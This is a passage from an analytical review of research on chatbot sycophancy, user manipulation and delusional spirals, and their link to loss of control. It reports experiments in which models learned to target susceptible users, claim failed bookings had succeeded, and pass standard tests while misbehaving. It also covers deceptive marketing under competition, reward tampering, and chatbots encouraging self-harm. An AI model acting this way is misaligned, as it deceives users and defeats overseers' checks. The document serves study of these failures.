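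Supporters of widening the field can accept that researchers in other disciplines know more about people. But a psychologist who discovers that a certain kind of praise makes lonely users more dependent cannot change how a developer trains its model. Someone has to turn the finding into a test or a training objective, which is ordinary work for an alignment researcher. The argument from expertise shows that the field would need psychologists to take on these harms, but not that it should leave them alone.

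### Would an aligned system manipulate its user?

If alignment research succeeded, manipulation might need no separate study, since a system that served its users' interests would not manipulate them. The safety researcher Ajeya Cotra compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited $1 trillion and must hire an adult to manage it. Some applicants are "saints" who care about the child's long-term welfare, some are "sycophants" who will do whatever wins the child's approval, and some are "schemers" with plans of their own. The child is bad at interviewing and may well choose wrongly. In this analogy, alignment research is the search for saints, and a reliable way to find them would also screen out the sycophants.

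The alignment researcher Rohin Shah defended Christiano's narrow definition on similar grounds in 2018. He argued that a well-motivated system would still make mistakes, but would realise that it should help people understand their own values and avoid drastic, irreversible actions until they did. Dai answered that realising this is easy, but helping is hard. A system also cannot tell which actions are irreversible without knowing what people value. For example, someone who has drifted away from old friends in favour of an AI companion can still call them, so in one sense the change is reversible, but they may no longer want to. Shah was less optimistic about protecting people's values from manipulation by other AI systems. He thought this would take great skill, but considered the problem further off.

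A larger gap in the argument concerns whose interests the system serves. Christiano's definition refers to the operator, which for a commercial chatbot is usually a company. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* warns that AI systems may end up aligned with companies that care about profit rather than people. A system fully devoted to such a company could manipulate users very effectively. The argument therefore works only for systems aligned with their users' considered interests, and people who want to widen the field want research on how to build such systems.

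### When the company is the problem

Critics of the industry start from the fact that companies decide whom AI systems serve. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023) does not object to selling products, but argues that this "financial sidequest" complicates working out how to build aligned systems.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) supports this kind of criticism with real accidents. The cases predate ChatGPT and involve cars and hospitals, but they include a death from overreliance. Raji and Dobbe took three research problems from a well-known 2016 AI safety paper that Christiano co-wrote, looked for real failures that seemed to fit each one, and asked whether the technical description captured what had gone wrong.

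In May 2016 a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, crashed into a truck in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot could not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. Safety researchers try to build AI systems that people can interrupt, and this driver could have taken over at any time. He was not ready to because he relied on Autopilot without understanding its limits. US investigators named overreliance as a key cause and criticised how the car checked whether its driver was paying attention.

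In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator behind the wheel was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved on their trips but "rarely did so", and investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

In the hospital case, a centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson. Privacy law kept its developers away from patient records, so they relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to be useful, and the hospital ended the project before any doctor felt confident enough to try it on a patient. IBM had more success with genetic data, which are consistent and well suited to machine learning. Raji and Dobbe conclude that some tasks are a poor fit for the technology, a possibility researchers can easily miss if they ask only how to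 make the system pursue the right objective.

Raji and Dobbe also stress the power people have to challenge companies. Subscribers sued Netflix after it released viewing data for a contest to improve its recommendations. US law protects video records unusually well, and Netflix cancelled its plans for another contest. The law gave people no similar power over screen addiction, and Raji and Dobbe saw little change in what companies did about it. This weakens the narrow group's argument that harms to users already get enough attention, since public concern about screen addiction was not enough to change the products.

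Raji and Dobbe argue that safety researchers should study how engineers specify, build, test and maintain systems in practice, and should base their research problems on real failures as well as theory. They also argue that the people a system affects should have a say in its safety requirements, including a meaningful way to object.

Someone who wants to widen alignment research could agree with nearly all of this. Keeping a driver alert is a technical problem about how people behave around machines, and a field that covered overreliance would have reason to work on it. Raji and Dobbe themselves ask for a broader framing of AI safety, and they object to a field that looks only at the machine. Their cases show that weak oversight can defeat a working safety feature, but a few selected accidents cannot show how often weak oversight is the main cause. Studying past accidents also offers little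 to someone who mainly fears an unprecedented catastrophe.

### Chat as a design choice

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) update the criticism in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* They say little about alignment research. They criticise the industry's decision to offer AI mainly as a general-purpose conversational partner, when it could have concentrated on specialised tools like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

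A search engine shows users several sources to compare, but a chatbot usually gives a single fluent answer, and the user cannot see which views it left out. It may then suggest ways to continue, which makes users feel in control but does not prompt them to question the answer itself. People also bring habits from conversation, including the expectation that the other party is competent and cooperative, even when they know it is a machine. Someone who came for help with homework can drift into confiding about their mental health, because both can happen in the same chat window.

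Workplace pressure and investment then make the habit harder to break. Some employers reward workers for using AI as much as possible, whether or not the work improves. Investors put money into data centres for chatbots, which leaves less for the alternatives.

The chatbot ELIZA offers some support for the view that the interface is to blame. Nobody had trained it to win approval, yet Weizenbaum thought that even short exposure could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Conversation alone may therefore cause some of the harm, regardless of whether the system has a goal or what that goal is.

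Ghosh and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy and acknowledge limits to each:

| Remedy | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tools without conversation | Sliders, simulations and visual controls that show how results change | Chat suits some people better, such as language learners and people with certain disabilities |
| AI as a component of other software | Parts with defined inputs and outputs that users can check and replace | People may still reach them through a chat window |
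| Chatbots that leave users more control | Several answers to a question of opinion, with sources | The model remains hard to inspect, and the labour and environmental costs stay the same |
| Policy | Public purchasing rules that favour transparent, specialised tools | Rules have limited reach into how models work inside |

They point to Google's NotebookLM, which works from documents the user supplies and cites them in its answers, as a sign that even chatbot companies can build differently. But they also care about changing who owns the computing power and sets the working conditions, because a specialised tool built on the same arrangements would reproduce many of the same harms.

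The quarrel experiment suggests that the interface is only part of the problem. Everyone in it talked to a chatbot, so the difference between the groups came from what the chatbots said. Removing conversation also does not remove the incentive to hold people's attention, since Molly Russell came to harm on an app that showed her posts and did not talk to her. Supporters of widening alignment research can argue from both cases that someone must study what a system optimises for, whatever its interface.

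Some of the evidence about companionship is also ambiguous. Ghosh and colleagues cite findings that people with smaller social networks are more likely to seek company from chatbots, and that more intensive use goes with lower wellbeing. Chatbots may be making these people unhappy, or people who are already unhappy may use them more. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the long-term effects still need study. A developer could test how much of the harm comes from the interface by giving some users a chat window and others a set of visual controls for the same model. Steering people away from a format they like would also raise the problem of paternalism.

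### Harm from systems that work as intended

Großmann also rejects alignment as a full remedy, but he focuses less on company incentives than on what happens when many people and AI systems interact. He argues that a well-aligned system can still take part in a harmful process, and that a group of well-aligned systems can behave badly together. He cites an experiment that used models Anthropic had trained to follow its written principles. Organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethics. He concedes that neither this study nor similar ones established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

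Feedback can turn an acceptable decision into a harmful pattern. If a police force sends more officers to one district, the officers will record more crime there, and a system that learns from those records will send still more officers, even if every record is accurate. AI could affect people's expectations of it in a similar way. Like Kirk and colleagues, Großmann worries that AI systems can change the values people judge them by, a problem he calls "performative target shift".

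Scale makes the problem worse, because a chatbot that fed a delusion in one conversation in a million would do so a thousand times in a billion. No general method can prove in advance that a complex system will behave as intended in every situation. Großmann notes that such mathematical limits describe the worst case, so they do not rule out success on narrow tasks.

He therefore wants developers and public institutions to monitor how AI affects society after release, instead of relying on a one-time certificate. They should be ready to act together when something goes wrong, for instance if AI agents flood a public consultation with comments. He also wants the people and firms that deploy agents to remain identifiable and answer for what the agents do. He still sees value in alignment research, but fears that waiting for it to succeed will delay measures people need now.

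This objection is strong against anyone who thinks alignment will be enough, but those who would widen the field don't claim that. Making AI flatter users less often helps them even if nobody can prove that the rate will never rise again. Whoever monitors AI's effects on people will also have to decide what to measure and how to tell harmful changes from welcome ones. Großmann would call this work risk management, while Kirk and colleagues would call much of it alignment research. Their disagreement is partly about terminology, but Großmann's view that money should go to resilience now is a real difference in priorities.

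### Could companies stop if they wanted to?

Changing developers' incentives might be enough if they already know how to prevent these harms, but otherwise even a company with the best intentions needs research. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users gives some evidence for both possibilities.

When OpenAI released the update, its standing instructions told the model to "match the user's vibe". Within three days, after complaints, the company told it instead to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Critics of the industry can point out that OpenAI chose the earlier wording. But the flattery continued in a milder form for months, which Yudkowsky and Soares take as evidence that developers cannot reliably steer their models even under public pressure.

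That conclusion assumes that OpenAI was trying as hard as it could, but the company acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied. When it released GPT-5 that August, it reported that new tests and training had cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. Bad publicity gave OpenAI a reason to act, but it still had to develop the tests and change the training. Other developers would have to do the same technical work to comply with a law against flattery. Even when companies have the means to prevent harm, they may not use them. Uber could already check on its operators but seldom did.

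## Do harms to users and loss of control have the same causes?

If the training flaws that make chatbots flatter people could also lead powerful systems to escape human control, work on one problem would help with the other. It would then matter less whether harms to users count as alignment research.

There is good reason to suspect that they share a cause. Developers cannot write down everything they want from a model, so they reward answers that look good to whoever checks them. Many accounts of loss of control start from this difference between what developers want and what they reward, because a capable system could learn to win approval by deceiving its checkers. A chatbot that flatters its user for a thumbs up seems to be doing something similar on a small scale. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flaws in their rewards, counts sycophancy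 as a major form of reward hacking. A model may learn phrases like "I agree with your perspective" because they tend to earn a reward regardless of what else the answer says.

The claim so far is about how training goes wrong. A stronger claim is that these tendencies are linked within a model, so a model that flatters its users is also more likely to deceive its developers, and removing the flattery makes it safer in general. There is good evidence that training on approval can produce manipulation, but much less evidence that sycophancy leads to other kinds of misbehaviour.

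### What models learn from users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed early on how far a model may go for approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and let it talk to simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the model to write more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, then let the new version talk to users and repeated the process. They chose four situations in which a harmful reply might please the user:

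| Situation | What the simulated user does | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewards encouragement | To encourage it |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket but cannot see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | Is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, and will enjoy it at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
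| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family learned it too.

Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy conversations with two kinds of user. Some had a description suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded harmful encouragement. The others seemed independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the susceptible group, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while it gave everyone else good advice. When the descriptions did not mention gullibility, the model could learn to use other differences between the groups.

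Researchers who worry about loss of control fear models that behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Tests also missed this model's bad behavior, though it responded only to information about the user and didn't have to detect that it was being tested. The version trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm in two ways. They mixed ordinary safety training into each round, but this did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on them would have thought it had worked. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best.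 In the booking conversations, it made the problem harder to detect, because the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

When the researchers let a trained model write private notes before it answered, the notes almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Training may have distorted the model's reasoning as well as its replies, but such notes do not reliably show what produces an answer.

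The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment cannot measure how often real people reward it. It does show that the problem can arise even if such people are rare.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found a similar effect when models competed for simulated customers, voters and social media audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. When the reward conflicted with the instructions, the models often followed the reward, and people who fear loss of control expect more powerful systems to do the same.

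### Where the pressure comes from in practice

Meta had a similar problem with the chatbot characters it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), its technical report, explains why Meta decided against training the characters directly on predicted thumbs up. Users tend to press the button at the end of a chat, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night, so the predictions favour flattery. Users also tend not to press it when the character asks a useful clarifying question. Meta now uses the predictions only to help rank candidate replies for its training data.

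Most developers also train on comparisons by recruited raters or volunteers, where the pressure to flatter seems weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), the newest test of where sycophancy comes from, examined three public collections of such comparisons. It counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. In a collection by Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. This 10.6-point gap was the largest of the three, and the smallest was 1.5 points. The gaps were often widest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

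Whether raters preferred agreeable replies depended largely on who they were. When users made invalid moral claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. Raters recruited in five countries for a project on diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these ratings, so training could still amplify even a weak preference.

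Developers can also let a language model grade answers against written criteria, which can accidentally reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values that seemed likely to produce flattery, the researchers then trained a small model on criteria that emphasised the value, and again on criteria that emphasised its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria emphasised the values and 36.9% when they emphasised the opposites. With randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions, so the typical effect is probably smaller than three points.

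The largest increase came from giving models information about the user, with no further training. When 14 models saw a one-paragraph profile of the person just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points. A profile of someone else made little difference. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles and questions were artificial, so these figures don't measure how often this happens with real users. But they suggest that a developer can make a model more sycophantic just by giving it a memory, which has little to do with the goals the model learned in training.

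### How OpenAI released a flattering model

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 combined several of these pressures in a product that 500 million people used each week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's short first explanation, attributed the update's sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

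OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and said only that each change may have contributed.

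Before release, the update did well on automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. Its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. Some expert testers who chatted with the model thought it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns because the test and trial results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

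OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later added sycophancy tests to its release reviews.

The user trial was a poor check on the training because it relied on much the same evidence. OpenAI had rewarded the model for thumbs up and then included thumbs up among the trial results it looked at, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass. Developers could make the same mistake with a more dangerous system if they judged it by measures it had already learned to satisfy.

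In other respects, the episode was unlike a loss of control. Users could see the flattery, and OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence that the model tried to hide it or to avoid being replaced. A capable system that did both would be a much harder problem, and the episode provides little evidence about whether training on approval would produce such a system.

### How true facts can mislead a rational user

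It is tempting to think that flattery harms only people who reason badly, or that a chatbot must lie to do serious damage. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model in which neither is true. Their imaginary user wants to know whether some claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe, and updates their beliefs perfectly according to the rules of probability. Each exchange has four steps:

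1. The user voices an opinion, choosing between the two sides in proportion to how strongly they believe each.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts that bear on the question. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial chatbot chooses at random, and a sycophantic one chooses whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced.
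4. The user updates their belief and the process repeats.

A simplified illustration, with invented numbers, shows the danger. Suppose someone thinks a false theory is as likely as not, which means odds of 1 to 1. A chatbot gives them five true facts that favour the theory and keeps quiet about those that count against it. The user assumes that nobody selected the facts, and on that assumption each one doubles the odds:

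1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

At odds of 32 to 1, the user gives the theory a probability of 32/33, or about 97%. All five facts are true and the arithmetic is correct, but the user wrongly treats the facts as a fair sample. If the chatbot could have found five such facts whether or not the theory was true, they were no evidence for it and the odds should have stayed at 1 to 1.

In the model of Chandra and colleagues, each fact changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5, but these changes accumulate over 100 exchanges. To reach 99% confidence, a user needs to hear at least 12 more facts for one side than for the other. An impartial chatbot rarely gives the false side that lead, because only 40% of the facts it reports support that side. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot can choose between two facts, and at least one of them will support the false belief 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). So when a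 user voices the false belief, the facts they hear tend to push them further towards it. When they voice the true belief, the chatbot can support it 84% of the time, which is why some users end up certain of the truth and others of the false belief.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. When the chatbot flattered in every reply and could invent facts, half of the users became that sure. Restricting it to true facts lowered the risk, but even when it flattered in only a tenth of its replies, the risk was higher than with an impartial chatbot.

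They then considered a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out from its replies how often it flattered. Suspicion made false certainty much rarer but did not prevent it. A chatbot that invented facts still raised the risk if it flattered in 10% to 50% of its replies, but the user noticed if it flattered more often. A chatbot that flattered only by selecting truths raised the risk whenever it did so in 20% or more of its replies. For suspicious users, selected truths were more dangerous than inventions, probably because selection is harder to notice. Transcripts show that Allan Brooks, the Canadian who believed he had discovered a new kind of mathematics, also came to suspect his chatbot of flattery, yet his delusion continued to grow.

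Real people can protect themselves from a sycophantic chatbot by consulting another source. Brooks escaped his delusion after he consulted a different chatbot. The imaginary user in Chandra and colleagues' model can't do this, though they present that user's perfect reasoning as the best defence anyone could have. Their model therefore shows how a delusion can grow, but doesn't estimate how often one will.

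It also shows that a chatbot can harm users without a plan to convince anyone of anything. The chatbot only supports whatever the user said last, so researchers who searched it for a hidden goal would not find one. Training it to tell the truth, a central aim of alignment research, would reduce the harm but not end it.

### Does sycophancy lead to other misbehaviour?

If sycophancy and more dangerous behaviour have a common cause inside the model, encouraging one should encourage the other. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a link. Williams and colleagues describe it as exploring whether models could progress from sycophancy to tampering with their own rewards, and report that the tampering appeared only in very rare cases, despite training sequences carefully designed to encourage it.

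Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one of their four situations often carried over to others. A model that learns to exploit one kind of user may therefore exploit another. But these behaviours were all ways of pleasing users, and none involved evading a developer's control.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that a version of GPT-4o that had learned in training to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on the paper's main measure of misalignment. The researchers did find a subtler warning sign inside the model, where a feature they associate with a toxic persona had become more active.

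In a more direct test, *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) deliberately made models sycophantic, then measured whether they had become more willing to deceive, assist with harmful requests or express hostile values. These measures rose by less than five percentage points. The models did tend to become better at noticing signs of a test, which matters for loss of control because a model has to recognise a test before it can behave well only for the test. In this experiment, however, that ability came with hardly any extra misbehaviour.

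Some evidence suggests that sycophancy and reward hacking can respond to the same treatment in opposite ways. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied methods that train a model to give similar answers to related prompts. They first trained some models to cheat on tasks and others to confirm users' correct arithmetic answers, after which the second group also confirmed wrong answers. They then applied seven of these methods to both groups. Cheating decreased in 63% of the runs, but sycophancy decreased in only 25%. One method cut cheating by an average of 55 percentage points and increased sycophancy by 19.

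Africa and Mani suggest that agreeing with the user is a single stable habit, which training for consistency can reinforce, whereas cheating takes many forms and breaks down more easily. This counts against treating sycophancy as just another kind of reward hacking. However, the misbehaviour was artificial, and sycophancy hardly changed in models that had already learned to follow instructions. They also did not test scheming, in which a model deliberately hides its aims. They expect scheming to be as stable as sycophancy, so the two might respond to the training in the same way.

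There is less evidence on the opposite question, whether reducing sycophancy also reduces other failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and reward hacking. The agents found a method that reduced each one. In further runs on larger models, they reduced all ten together, which shows that developers need not choose between protecting users and preventing more dangerous behaviour. But those runs targeted all ten failures, so they cannot show that reducing one would reduce the rest. Chen and colleagues also found that improvements from training against a single test did not carry over to other tests. If narrow training does not generalise well even within one type of failure, reducing sycophancy seems unlikely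 to prevent power seeking.

A better experiment would train a model against sycophancy alone and then measure the other nine failures. Until someone finds a substantial effect, people who want to prevent loss of control have little reason to expect much from work on sycophancy, beyond what they can learn from it about faulty rewards.

### Two readings of AI-linked delusions

How people interpret the cases in which chatbots fed users' delusions depends on what they think training does. In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, Yudkowsky and Soares take these cases as evidence that developers do not get what they train for. They argue that training gives a model drives that resemble its developers' intentions in ordinary conditions but can differ from them in unusual ones. In their view, the model has the information that it shouldn't feed delusions, but that information does not determine its behavior. They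 add that the chatbot that had helped Brooks out of his delusion also began to feed a delusion when journalists tested it.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think that today's chatbots are plotting to make people psychotic. They point out that when a chatbot has a hedge fund manager under its influence, it does not ask him to pay vulnerable people to talk to it.

The same cases can also look like partial successes. Developers rewarded warmth and enthusiasm and got models that showed both, even towards people who needed to hear that they were wrong. Sometimes a company asks for unhealthy behaviour outright, as xAI did when it instructed a companion chatbot to be extremely jealous. On this reading, chatbots are like compulsive games and endless scrolling. What they do is fairly close to what people value, but they are so good at giving people what they want that the small difference does real harm.

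The experiments suggest that models often learn exactly what their training rewards. The model in the user-feedback experiment learned which 2% of users to encourage, and the criteria for social harmony explicitly favoured leaving errors uncorrected. Neither result is easy to describe as an alien drive. But OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy when it released the flattering update, so its training had rewarded behaviour the company didn't intend. Both readings are consistent with this, but they disagree about whether better rewards would be enough to fix it.

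Developers can reduce inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on questions designed to provoke it, and before they added any personal information, the rate ranged from 0.2% to 48%. But low rates on a test do not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who expected companies to suppress visible symptoms. A better test would be whether models that pass also behave well in long conversations unlike those in their training.

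The claim that the model knows better is also weaker than it sounds. A chatbot may give sensible advice about delusions in a fresh conversation and still fail to recognise a delusion after hundreds of messages that treat it as true. That would be a failure to apply knowledge rather than indifference, and it might need a different remedy, such as having another model review long conversations.

### Which harms share a cause with loss of control

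The false claim that a booking succeeded comes closest to what people fear from more powerful systems. The model won approval because the user could not see what it had done, and overseers of a highly capable system would be in a similar position. The targeting of susceptible users also resembles what people fear, because tests of average behaviour missed it. Methods that reveal what a model actually did, or find the rare conditions under which it misbehaves, should help with both harms to users and loss of control.

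Ordinary flattery and loss of control can come from the same training mistake, which is rewarding a model for approval instead of for what the developer wanted. Research on better rewards therefore helps with both problems, but developers would still have to test for flattery separately. Users' delusions often begin with flattery and then grow because of how people update their beliefs, which research on the model alone will not explain.

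People can rely too much on a model even when nothing is wrong with its aims. When a lawyer files a brief citing cases that a chatbot invented, the chatbot may have been trying to help but made a mistake that the lawyer failed to check. Emotional dependence can develop because a model has learned to seek approval, because its maker designed it to be clingy, or because a lonely person finds it good company.

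Other harms come from systems that reliably pursue a bad target, such as the jealous companion or the app that kept showing Molly Russell material about self-harm. More reliable control would not protect these users, and it could give the company a more effective product. *CharacterFlywheel* describes an example at Meta, which trained one version of its characters too hard on a model of what users prefer. The scores rose unusually high while the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%, which is typical of reward hacking. Meta then limited how far it pushed the scores, and two versions later an update increased the depth of engagement by 11.2%. Meta had corrected a flaw that alignment researchers worry about, and its chatbots became better at holding people's attention, which may or may not have been good for them.

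## How common and how serious the harms are

How much researchers should study harms to users depends partly on how common and severe those harms are. No single study measures both well. Researchers who sample ordinary conversations can count warning signs, but they rarely learn what happened to the person afterwards. Those who collect accounts from people who were harmed learn a lot about the damage but almost nothing about how rare it is. Experiments can show that a chatbot caused an effect, but most last only minutes or weeks.

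### Warning signs in ordinary conversations

The best estimate of frequency comes from Sharma and colleagues, who examined 1.5 million Claude conversations. They looked at how often a conversation might leave someone "disempowered", meaning that the person's beliefs become less accurate, their value judgements stop being their own, or their actions no longer fit their values. Someone in a troubled relationship could suffer all three if a chatbot confirms without question that their partner is manipulative, tells them to put self-protection ahead of talking things through, and drafts an angry message that they send as written.

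The researchers also looked for four "amplifying factors", which are not harms in themselves but may make harm more likely. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the rate of severe cases for each:

| What the researchers looked for | What counts as severe | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| *Kinds of distortion* | | |
| Reality | The chatbot confirms delusions or presents invented information as fact | 1 in 1,300 |
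| Value judgement | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| *Amplifying factors* | | |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis or in danger | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user's sense of who they are depends on the chatbot | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | The user cannot get through the day without it | 1 in 2,500 |
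| Authority | The user submits to it as a master or a god | 1 in 3,900 |

Mild distortion of each kind was much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Examples include a chatbot being a little sycophantic or letting a small factual error pass.

The rates behind these averages differ widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of Claude's use. A chatbot that people use mainly for companionship could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude.

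In most cases of reality distortion, Claude endorsed something the user already believed, with words like "CONFIRMED", and it rarely made things up. Users asked for these verdicts, wanting to know whether they were wrong or what they should say, and they usually accepted the answer. Anthropic concludes that making models less sycophantic is necessary but will not be enough, because people also give up their own judgement without flattery. If that is right, researchers who study only the model will miss part of the problem.

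Most of these figures describe potential harm. A conversation can count as severe because Claude confirmed a delusion, whether or not any harm followed. Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had adopted or acted on a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. They found signs that people had acted against their own values, and usually regretted it, in 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600. They think these are probably underestimates, because they could see only one conversation at a time and few people return to tell a chatbot that its advice harmed them.

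Errors in the grading could push the estimates the other way. A language model graded the conversations, and more than 95% of the grades the researchers checked were within one level of human grades on a four-level scale. That is good agreement for common categories, but severe cases are so rare that a few mistakes can change the estimate substantially. If the grader wrongly labelled just 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe reality distortion, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the reported rate. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the numbers as precise.

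They also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Users may have liked something other than the distortion, since each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious chatbot.

In the same rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain this, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects. But different people may now be rating conversations. As models make fewer ordinary mistakes, users have less reason to rate a conversation about code, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the sample. People may also have become more willing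 to confide in a chatbot. According to Anthropic, sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, so the models' behaviour is not an obvious explanation for the rise.

### From conversations to people

Rates this low can still mean many cases. As an illustration, Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At Claude's rate for severe reality distortion potential, 0.076%, the daily number would be:

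100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations

The number of people affected depends on how often the same person has such a conversation. At 76,000 conversations a day, the total over 30 days would be about 2.3 million. That would mean 2.3 million people if each conversation involved a different person, or 76,000 if the same people each had one every day. The study could not link conversations by the same user, so it can't narrow this range. At the lower rate for people who seemed to adopt or act on a false belief, the daily figure falls to 48,000 conversations.

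The illustration also depends on other chatbots behaving like Claude and attracting similar users. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary substantially between companies, and have published their grading instructions so others can run the same test.

### Delusions

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat histories of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had. Some volunteered through an online survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The histories contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, about four-fifths of them with GPT-4o.

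The researchers listed 28 behaviors to look for in the messages, such as expressing a delusion or claiming that the chatbot has feelings, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check every message for them. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5% they ascribed great significance to the user or the user's ideas, for example by calling an idea the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". In 21.2% they claimed or implied that they were sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. About half the users had developed pseudoscientific theories on subjects such as faster-than-light travel.

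The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. They did worse with the 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging the violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures, 17% and 33%, for how often they encouraged it. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

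After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. Kirk and colleagues worry that chatbots may use social cues to keep people talking, and this result fits that concern. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people become romantic when they are already absorbed in a conversation. Moore and colleagues describe these results as correlations and call for studies that could separate the two explanations.

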